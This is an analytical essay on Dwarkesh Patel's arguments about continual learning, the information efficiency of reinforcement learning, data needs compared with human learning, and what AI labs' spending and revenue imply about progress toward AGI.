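Sutton and Javed object to the whole approach. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs are approximations that it has to keep correcting from its own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks nobody would have needed the phrase "continual learning" before the current boom, because all learning was continual.

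Their hypothesis is a good reason not to rely on dreaming alone, but it doesn't show that rehearsal is useless. Pilots learn a lot in simulators that leave out most of the world, and a model could also check its rehearsals against the next day's work. Patel accepts much of Sutton's picture. In a reply to his interview with Sutton, transcribed on Metacast, he says he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that "will almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

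*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a way to combine quick learning with lasting memory. The model first stores new information in fast, fragile memory modules. It periodically moves this information into slower, more stable parameters and resets the fast memory, gradually gaining capacity. Most self-distillation methods keep the model the same size, so new lessons have to share space with old ones. The paper also describes a 2026 method close to what Patel wants, in which a deployed model extracts lessons from its interactions, distils them into its weights and continues running with the new weights.

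### Frequent fine-tuning and pooled lessons

Kokotajlo himself calls the early version of the weekly and daily training runs in *AI 2027* "janky" and "unprincipled". Crude updates would be useful even if they only taught the model what thousands of customers have in common. They could teach it one customer's preferences only if it learns enough from a few examples, and Pathways AI warns that data from a single user may bring disappointing gains.

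The founders of the start-up Engram, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe their approach in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They train a team's knowledge into the weights until the model knows the company as an employee of several years would. To do this they use adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. This is the company's account of its aim, and a fair test would compare the adapted model with the same model using good notes.

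Adapters also lower the cost of serving personalized models. A provider normally keeps one copy of the weights on its chips and uses it to answer many users at once. If every user had a personal copy, the chips would have to hold and read a whole model for one person's requests. Patel estimates in his August 2026 essay, according to the Metacast transcript, that this could be more than 100 times less efficient. With adapters, users can still share the main model. O'Neill and Partridge argue that continual learning costs more for more general models, so a model that only has to learn one company's work should be much cheaper to keep up to date than one that must stay good at everything.

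Giving each team its own model would lose the advantage that makes Patel so optimistic, that copies can share what they learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a solution that Beren Millidge suggested to him in conversation. Specialised agents would do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil them all in one batch. Each agent might consist of what Karpathy calls a "cognitive core", plus the knowledge and skills for its job.

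Distilling in batches should reduce forgetting, because lessons from many jobs are in the same training run and no single job comes last. Pathways AI describes a version that takes less compute, in which a developer averages the weights of models that have trained on different things. The average often keeps much of what each model learned, so a lab could give everyone a personal agent, merge the agents, send out copies of the result and repeat. This might work well within one company, but privacy and security would be obstacles to merging across companies, since a merged model might reveal one firm's methods to its competitors.

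Pooling could also make up for slow learning. A reader commenting on the December essay imagines a collective of AI agents that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 10,000 copies, the collective would have the data in a tenth of the time a person needs. The reader admits that this fails for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars.

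Patel expects diminishing returns. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. This is plausible for skills that consultants share. It applies less to knowledge of a particular client's habits, the kind of knowledge he has always said makes employees valuable, because each client's habits are new to the model however many other clients it has served.

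A model that changes every night would also be harder to test. Chan points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model. If each customer's copy learned different things, the developer would have to keep checking whether earlier test results still held for each one.

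## Estimates and a training experiment: how much data models need

Self-distillation gives a model a correction at every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) often gives it one pass-or-fail result for a whole attempt. Patel published *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought* on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 17 November 2025, estimating in bits how much a model can learn from that result. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

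### What one attempt can teach

Patel splits the efficiency of training into two parts:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, had written about samples per FLOP two months earlier, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining every token is a sample, and Ord estimates that a well-trained model still gets about 3 bits from each one. In RL the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that it writes a million tokens. He concludes that RL on the hardest tasks gives something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

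Ord says these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. He checks the 3 bits by dividing the supposed size of GPT-4 by the supposed size of its training text, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The same calculation for Llama 3 70B gives only about 0.075 bits per token, so that model can't have stored anything close to 3. If 0.075 is the right figure, pretraining's advantage over RL with 10,000-token attempts falls from 30,000 times to about 750 times.

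Patel's essay is mostly about the other part, bits per sample. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p. A pass-or-fail reward then teaches it, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In reinforcement learning, a pass/fail result gives the model an average of 1 bit of information at a 50% pass rate. At 1% it gives about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure is no surprise. The formula doesn't include the length of the attempt, so at the same pass rate the model learns no more from two hours of failed work than from ten seconds of it. Patel puts the gain from supervised learning at −log₂ p, where p is the pass rate, which is 6.6 bits at 1%.

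His example is a model completing "The sky is". A supervised learner sees "blue" and adjusts, while an RL learner tries "halcyon", learns that this is wrong, tries "serendipity", and has around 100,000 possible tokens to try.

On a linear scale, Patel's two curves cross at a 50% pass rate, and RL is ahead above that. He thinks this makes RL look better than it is, because he believes each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. When he plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale instead, RL is competitive only in a narrow range of high pass rates, where the model is already good at the task.

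Readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site found mistakes in both charts. Supervised learning can never teach less than RL, because a model that sees the right answer also finds out whether its own answer was right. In one reader's example, a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the right answer teaches it 1.49 bits on average, while a pass or fail teaches it 0.91. With only two possible answers, the methods teach the same amount, because a model told that its answer is wrong can infer that the other is right. The correction helps Patel's argument, because it removes the region where RL seemed to teach more.

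The objection to the logarithmic scale counts against Patel's argument. Scaling laws describe how error falls with computation, and nobody has shown that they apply to pass rates in the way he assumes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake means failure. A model that gets 10% of steps wrong passes about 0.003% of the time. At a 5% error rate it passes 0.6% of the time, and at 1% it passes 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises the pass rate roughly 10,000-fold, so a model may move beyond near-zero pass rates much faster than Patel's chart implies.

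A low pass rate also makes training erratic. At 1%, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes, in which case the model learns almost nothing from it. A batch with one success produces a large update that depends on luck. RL therefore works best when the model succeeds about half the time. Patel thinks this is why self-play has been so productive, since playing an opponent of nearly equal skill keeps the model's win rate near 50%.

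He also uses the formula to explain why RL seems only to bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no signal, so RL can't start. When a general method and a shortcut both pass the test, the model will have tried the shortcut far more often, so RL reinforces it more. Patel suspects that this is how a model can win coding competitions and still leave obvious bugs in a real project.

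Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found something close to this, with an exception. They trained the public model Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. RL may have made common some strategies that the original model would have used once in a thousand attempts. Training on mathematics also helped with some unrelated tasks and hurt others, and many of these effects reversed when the researchers trained a Gemma model on the same problems.

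### Few bits, but useful ones

Patel admits that a bit of information from RL is worth more than a bit from pretraining, because it is about succeeding at a task and most internet text isn't. But he argues that a model can only collect these bits once it succeeds at the task at a reasonable rate.

Beren Millidge, one of the researchers in Patel's September 2026 debate, made much more of this in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He had accepted Ord's reasoning at first but couldn't reconcile it with the fact that, in practice, RL can noticeably improve a model after ten updates to its weights. He also notes that RL works better than supervised training on the model's own successful attempts, even though training on them token by token provides vastly more bits than a pass or fail. Millidge concludes that most of the bits in a transcript concern wording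 that made no difference to the result, and that they drown out the few that mattered.

But he agrees with Patel that the model has to succeed sometimes before RL can begin. He says RL couldn't teach a model a language from nothing because that takes too many bits. Developers therefore first train the model on examples similar to the RL tasks, a step they call mid-training.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give a small example of how much worked examples can matter. They built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model has to diagnose a failed training run. The untrained model scored 0.311, and 15 steps of RL took it to 0.314. Training on 1,200 expert demonstrations took it to 0.785 on the hard tasks. Another 60 steps of RL after the demonstrations raised the score by 0.22 points out of 100, which could be chance.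 Their RL method learns by comparing attempts, and the remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, so it probably had little to learn from. Leading labs run RL for much longer and at a larger scale, so this doesn't show how much they gain from it.

More informative feedback would raise the limit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a written comment of 1,024 tokens could carry up to 17,600. That maximum counts every possible string of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so a real comment carries far less. Still, an editor learns more from a sentence about why a clip didn't work than from a mark out of ten. Patel similarly argues that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns a great deal, but hardly any of it from the fact that it failed.

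### Ord's millionfold estimate

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel objects that people use pretraining's smooth trend to lend credibility to predictions about progress from RL, which has no well-fitted public trend. He cites Ord's estimate that RL computation would have to grow about a millionfold to produce a gain similar to one GPT generation.

Ord's method appears in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest, one against the computation OpenAI spent on RL and the other against inference, the computation a finished model spends on answering. Both charts cover a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more inference takes accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL takes it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half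 as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain:

increase in RL = (increase in inference)²

A gain that takes 100 times more inference would then take 10,000 times more RL. Ord checks this against a later chart, in which OpenAI's models' scores rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL. He also finds that o3, which had ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the formula predicts.

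The last step converts this into GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining computation than the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, so two generations would be worth about a million times more.

Developers could afford the first millionfold increase in RL computation because they started from almost nothing. Ord thinks it at most doubled the total cost of training. Then xAI showed a chart for Grok 4 in which RL used as much computation as pretraining. From that point, ten times as much RL makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive, and another millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production. So he expects future gains to come mainly from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them.

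Small changes to the inputs change the answer a lot. If the RL slope is 55% of the inference slope, which is what 33% to 66% gives, the million becomes less than 300,000. If 100 times more training were worth only 100 times more inference, the million would become 10,000. One of the two studies behind that conversion between training and inference was about board games.

A commenter on the version of the essay posted as *How well does RL scale* noticed a problem with Ord's explanation, which linked RL's poor scaling to the small amount of information in each attempt. If RL always needed 10,000 times more computation than pretraining, its line on the chart would move sideways without getting flatter. The line gets flatter only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. The commenter listed several reasons why it might, including longer attempts, which Ord agreed were part of the explanation.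 He noted that the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 while DeepSeek trained R1, so each attempt took more computation but still ended in one result. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the computation allows only ten times the steps. The commenter expected RL to need the 1.5th or 2nd power of the pretraining increase, not the 3rd. One GPT generation would then need between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL.

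In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gave a broader reply. It objects that Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers, although he had found a version with the scale marked. Its stronger objection is that the slope depends on the RL method. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with far less computation than o1 used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the cost.

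Epoch AI also thinks that the cost of inference won't stay a burden, because the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Some of that fall may not be real, since small models trained on the output of large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Falling prices also don't remove Ord's worry, which is about the cost of the best model available. A user who pays $1 a day for AI won't pay $1,000 a day for a model one generation better.

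RL also has better public trends now than Patel allowed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which came out two months before his December essay, fits RL results to an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The early part of a run predicted the final score well, and different methods had different ceilings. In April 2026 Meta reported "smooth, predictable gains" from RL on its model Muse Spark, with success on the training problems rising by a steady amount each time computation grew by the same factor. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves, which predicted later results better for some mixes of training problems and some test subjects than for others. All these curves describe progress on one set of tasks within one training run. They don't show how much a model would improve across every kind of work for a given amount of money, as pretraining's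 trend seemed to, and Patel says RL lacks such a trend.

### A lifetime of words against trillions of tokens

Patel's June 2026 essay on sample efficiency, titled *The data black hole at the center of AI* on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, describes RL as a way of producing data. The developer uses computation to find the attempts that pass, then trains the model to predict them. This only works if the model sometimes passes, so the developer also needs experts in every field to write out examples. Patel says at least hundreds of experts do this for each skill, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

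He then compares how much a model reads with how much a person hears and reads, estimating the human rate at about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times, so Patel's "close to a million fold" is near the top of his range.

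Estimates of how much language a person takes in by adulthood vary more than tenfold. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, or 22 million to 216 million over 18 years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of about 350 million for a person of college age. Even compared with 350 million words, 10 trillion tokens of training data is nearly 30,000 times as much. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person taking in 30,000 words a day would need more than 800,000 years to get through the training text of a small Llama model.

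The ratio is harder to interpret, because Patel defines sample efficiency within a single domain, while the ratio covers all of them, and the model ends up knowing far more law, chemistry and Portuguese than any one person. His examples of single skills are fairer comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and anyone can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control in a few hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to make robots useful at complex, open-ended tasks.

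One objection is that evolution did our pretraining for us. Patel's Believer made this argument in 2023, but Patel now rejects it. He says the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. (At two bits per base pair, the genome is under 1 gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but that the equivalent of training still happens during a person's life. He adds that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model needs so many more examples than an educated adult to learn a new skill.

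Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had only 1,000 times as much data as a person. He replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else, and that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But a deaf child still sees and a blind child still hears, so this shows that a person can do without any one sense, not that sensory data as a whole is unimportant.

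*Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. With more data, they improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at word meanings and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Perhaps children learn much of this from the scene in front of them, which a transcript leaves out. Frank's result supports Patel more. Children learn words faster as they gain experience, but language models don't, even when trained on speech to children. This is evidence that children have a better way of learning, not just richer data.

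A third reply is that bigger models learn more from each token, and the brain is bigger, with about 100 trillion synapses against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Patel answers with the Chinchilla formula, which adds a penalty for limited size to a penalty for limited text. The two are about equal when a model has the best balance of size and text. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its text penalty can grow by a factor of about 1.84 without making the total loss worse. The text penalty shrinks slowly as text is added, roughly as D^−0.28, where D is the amount of text, so the model needs only about a ninth of the text. Patel rounds the saving to a factor of 10. That would close very little of a 50,000-fold gap, so he concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The formula comes from one kind of network and can't rule out that another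 kind learns better, but that possibility is broadly consistent with his conclusion.

This inefficiency doesn't matter commercially if developers can afford it, and Patel accepts that they often can, by spreading the cost over billions of sessions. If a skill costs $10 million to teach and customers use it 100 million times, it costs ten cents a use. If a procedure costs the same to teach but only one firm uses it, 1,000 times a year, it costs $10,000 a use in the first year. So unless models learn more efficiently, how much of the economy they can automate depends on how much work is common to many firms. Patel expects even software engineering to have enough unusual problems that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

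### Why rivals catch up so quickly

The June essay gives another argument that data drives progress. Epoch AI had reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel reasons that a rival can copy a company's data by training on answers collected from its public service, but can't copy its hyperparameters or improvements to its network's design that way. If those were the main source of progress, he says, catching up would be harder.

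But a model's answers reflect everything that went into making it. If a lab improved its model with a better optimiser, the answers would improve too, and a rival who trained on them would get part of the benefit without knowing about the optimiser. The success of copying shows that abilities can pass from one model to another through text, but not how the original model got them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to companies training small models on the output of their own larger ones, and this would happen whatever had made the larger ones good.

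Six months earlier, in December, Patel had offered other explanations, suggesting that labs stay close together because they hire each other's staff, hear rumours and work out how rivals' products function. All of these spread design ideas as easily as data. The four-month estimate may also be too short if models trained on other models' output do better on benchmarks than in real use.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 models that separates the contributions of computation, progress shared across the field and each company's own advantages. A company's better data and its better network design would both count as its own advantage, so comparing companies can't separate their effects. That requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

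### The study with Jerry Han

Patel and Han did this for pretraining, in the study published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 text and vice versa. Every model used the same tokenizer and context length, and they looked for the best balance of parameters and text for each combination. Patel later told Farrens that the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000, and that the data ran to 2026, though the published study stops at 2025.

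They compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because the models had learned from different text and their losses weren't comparable. They then measured how much less computation a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score. By this measure, in the largest runs, of 10¹⁹ FLOP, data improved 12.0-fold over six years and model designs improved 3.7-fold, or 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold per year.

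Patel and Han say improvements in data and design are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a design effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent savings in computation should multiply to about 44-fold, and they report a combined improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the computation saved by newer data and newer designs seems to overlap a good deal, even if their effects on the score roughly add up. The 88% is also less certain because it comes from a grid with one training run per combination.

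The results depend on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users linked to. Patel and Han think this is because models score higher on OLMES when they are familiar with ordinary English prose. A programming test would probably have given a different ranking.

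The study's bigger limit is scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Ord estimates that pretraining leading models takes around 10²⁵ FLOP, a million times more. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, enough for the small run but not for a large one, so the study measures how good a dataset is but leaves out most of the value of having more data. A small model also needs more carefully selected data, while Patel and Han think a large one can train on almost anything and still learn what is useful.

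Small runs also miss much of the benefit of better designs. Patel and Han suggest that the designers' main achievement was making very large runs possible without the training breaking down, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't need that help. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says most software progress may be better data, but that much of the rest may come from a handful of changes to algorithms that matter more in larger runs. An earlier estimate put all software progress in pretraining at about 3x a year, nearly double Patel and Han's figure, though its 95% interval ran from 1.5x to 64x.

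The experiment does support Patel's claim in the June essay that most of the improvement came from giving models better text. The comparison with human lifetimes can't test this, because it shows how far models are behind people but not whether they are catching up. If the best ratio of text to parameters stays the same, a design that needs 3.7 times less computation needs about half as much text. On this evidence, six years of better designs only halved the text a small model needs, while the gap with people is a factor of tens of thousands at least.

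The experiment supports his claims about experts much less. The public datasets improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering the web and producing synthetic text, and Patel and Han tested neither human expert data nor RL environments. By November 2026 Patel saw this as a reason for optimism. Machine learning researchers can filter data without knowing any other field, and Greenblatt had pointed out that automated researchers could train on different selections of text and see which did best. In June Patel had instead emphasised data that lawyers and consultants have to write by hand.

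## Company behaviour and revenue: the December 2025 essay

Patel treats the high cost of the experts who write worked examples for AI labs as evidence of what the labs expect from their own models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says he can't understand people who think AGI is close and also approve of the huge effort going into RL on checkable tasks.

### What the labs pay to teach

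A supply chain of companies builds environments where the labs' models practise tasks such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel points out that people don't rehearse every program they might need. An accountant who joins a firm with unfamiliar software learns it in the first few weeks. Patel concludes that either models will soon learn on the job too, and the labs are wasting money on Excel training, or they won't, and AGI isn't imminent.

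Patel quotes Beren Millidge in support. Millidge thinks the labs have spent billions of dollars on PhDs, doctors and other experts who write questions and answers aimed at the exact abilities that benchmarks measure. This reminds him of expert systems, older programs in which specialists encoded their knowledge as explicit rules. Specialists now supply examples of their reasoning instead, and developers train models to imitate them. This led Millidge to expect AGI slightly later.

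Patel sees the same thing in robotics. People quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough and that robots mostly lack an algorithm that learns as people do. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. But a person operating a robot has handled dishes since childhood and only has to learn the controls, so robots may lack physical experience as well as a good learning algorithm.

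A lab's spending on lessons doesn't show that it expects human-like learning to be far off, because the lessons can pay for themselves before they become obsolete. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on office-software environments and earns an extra $2 billion from them, after other costs, over the next two years. If a model that learns for itself then makes them useless, the lab has still doubled its money. The purchase would be a mistake only if the lab expected that model within about a year. So the spending is decent evidence that the labs don't expect human-like learning in the next few months, but a lab that expects it in three years would buy the same lessons as one that expects it in fifteen.

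Patel considers another defence of the spending, that the labs are using clumsy methods to build an automated AI researcher, which will then find better ones. He thought this very implausible in 2025, though he accepted much of it within a year. He also objects that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so a lab with that plan wouldn't bother to teach it. But labs also need money to fund their research. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A company losing that much has good reason to sell consultants a better tool for making slides while its researchers work on something else.

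Training in these environments may also build skills beyond the tasks they cover. A reader commenting on the December essay thinks that enough varied environments might give models a general ability to act, as pretraining gave them general knowledge, and produce an agent that can enter a new situation, take notes and work out what to do. A lab could check this by testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training.

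Patel raised the environments with Dario Amodei on the podcast in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic sees plenty of generalisation beyond tasks whose results can be checked. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, though he thinks models do less well outside those tasks. His simpler explanation for the environments is that training on them clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't.

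Patel's reasoning points in the opposite direction when applied to labs' spending on computing. In February Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was investing more cautiously than Amodei's forecasts implied, and excused it because a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overextending. By November Anthropic had disclosed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its headcount and revenue per employee imply revenue of about $35 billion over the previous 12 months, so the commitments equal roughly 25 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic must expect to grow enormously, but not necessarily to reach AGI, since ordinary demand for coding tools might fill the data centres. Still, if the Excel lessons are a sign of modest expectations, the computing contracts are also evidence of what labs expect.

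### Skills that only one workplace needs

Even if models could learn on the job, it might cost less to teach a skill once in training than to have every customer's copy learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers and terminals, but says people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

His example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist didn't expect AI to do her work soon. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook deep learning problem and that "we could easily train for that."

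Patel doesn't dispute that someone could train a model for this task, but he argues that the training would only suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist would soon have another small task that needed its own training. If a custom classifier cost $20,000 to build and saved her 20 minutes a week, at $60 an hour it would save about $1,000 a year and take about twenty years to recover its cost. A new technician could learn the task from a colleague in an afternoon. Patel thinks an office worker does a hundred things a day that need this kind of judgement, and that the list changes daily.

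The argument depends on the price of the classifier. If a coding agent could build and check one for $100, it would pay for itself in about five weeks. The biologist might not need a classifier if a model could learn from a dozen labelled slides in its context window. But somebody would still have to notice each task, label the examples and check the results. With a hundred small tasks a day, this could easily take longer than the tasks themselves.

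### Missing abilities or slow adoption

Patel thinks AI has seen limited use outside programming because models lack the necessary abilities. He calls the common explanation, that new technology always takes a long time to spread, "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join the economy immediately, and answers that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

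Patel thinks an AI worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb the skills of the company's other AI workers. Hiring people is risky because an employer can't easily tell a good candidate from a bad one, but a company that had tested a model could start another copy of it.

Byrnes makes the same comparison in the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. When a reader asks where the extra demand in an economy full of AIs would come from, Byrnes suggests answering that for a growing human population and then replacing "humans" with "AGIs". He thinks many economists have one set of intuitions about workers and another about machines, and that both mislead them about AGI.

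Immigrants don't always fit in so quickly. A foreign doctor often has to requalify before treating patients, and a capable AI might face similar rules. The comparison is still a good reason to think that today's models aren't equivalent to skilled people, since companies would otherwise adopt them much faster. But someone who blames slow adoption for the models' limited economic effect can accept this and still expect that effect to grow much larger, so the comparison proves less than Patel needs.

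Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends roughly that view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk he gave at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He divides a technology's spread into four stages: models gain abilities, companies build products on them, people start using the products, and organisations restructure around the technology. He thinks the last stage takes decades and hasn't really begun, even in software engineering.

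Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. A steam engine used to drive a whole factory through gears and belts, and owners at first just replaced it with an electric generator. This didn't work. They took 40 years to learn to use electricity's ability to deliver power anywhere, which let them rearrange the building around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

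Patel makes an exception for coding, where Narayanan says language models became so influential because coding agents turned their latent abilities into something programmers could use. In other jobs, the models may already have the abilities, but nobody has built the product. Patel could reply that software work is unusually easy to build products for because so much of it is already text.

Patel and Narayanan disagree less about current models than about future ones. Narayanan doesn't expect AI agents to be drop-in replacements for workers, and Patel complains that they aren't. But Patel thinks a real AGI would be a drop-in replacement and would spread faster than new employees do, while Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan also accepts that his framework might fail if something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past.

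Company spending on AI gives some support to both sides. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), more than half of the Fortune 500 and over 30% of the Global 2000 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026. So adoption is broad, but $100,000 is about the cost of one office worker, and these companies typically employ tens of thousands of people. Only around 250 customers paid $10 million or more.

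Anthropic's existing customers, though, were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before, based on the net revenue retention of about 900% reported by Financial Express. Companies can evidently adopt AI quickly when they find it useful, as Patel would expect. But they did so while the models still couldn't learn on the job, which suggests that better models or better use of them can create a lot of value without that ability. Anthropic's filing covers what customers paid, not what they earned as a result, so it can't show whether the spending was profitable.

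Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the head of Google DeepMind, gave an intermediate view in a July 2026 interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He thinks AI is advancing extremely fast but companies will take a while to make it productive. He said AI was already very useful for writing code and was beginning to be useful in law and call centres, but companies couldn't yet close whole departments and rebuild themselves around it.

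### Checking the revenue sum

Patel argues that if models had reached AGI, people would spend trillions of dollars a year on tokens, because knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions. He says the labs' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude off" and takes this as evidence that the models are nowhere near as capable as those workers.

When he wrote this, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $30 billion a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would finish 2025 with $20 billion in annualised revenue (revenue over a short period scaled up to a full year), according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to more than double, and perhaps nearly triple, to around $26 billion in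 2026, which implies roughly $10 billion at the time. Altman's figure is a public statement by the company, whereas Anthropic's is an internal projection that reached the press without a named source.

If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, $30 billion is three orders of magnitude less. For the gap to be four, they would have to earn $300 trillion, more than twice what the whole world produces in a year. The gap is smaller if $30 billion is compared with what people would spend on AGI, which Patel puts in the trillions. At $3 trillion, it is two orders of magnitude.

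The labs were still a very long way from replacing knowledge workers, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the error. But each order of magnitude matters when revenue grows this fast. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express. At that pace, a company would close a gap of three orders of magnitude in three years.

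In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. This is also the company's own figure, but it comes from a filing with the American securities regulator, and Anthropic faces legal penalties if it misleads investors. That annual rate is more than twice the two labs' combined rate when Patel wrote, and 2.6 times the internal projection for 2026. Assuming OpenAI's revenue was about the same, the total would be around $136 billion a year. $30 trillion is about 220 times that, or 2.3 orders of magnitude more.

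Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss, losing $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss over nine months was far larger, at about $104 billion, but mostly reflects changes in the accounting value of its financing. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few customers, with the five largest providing about a quarter of its revenue.

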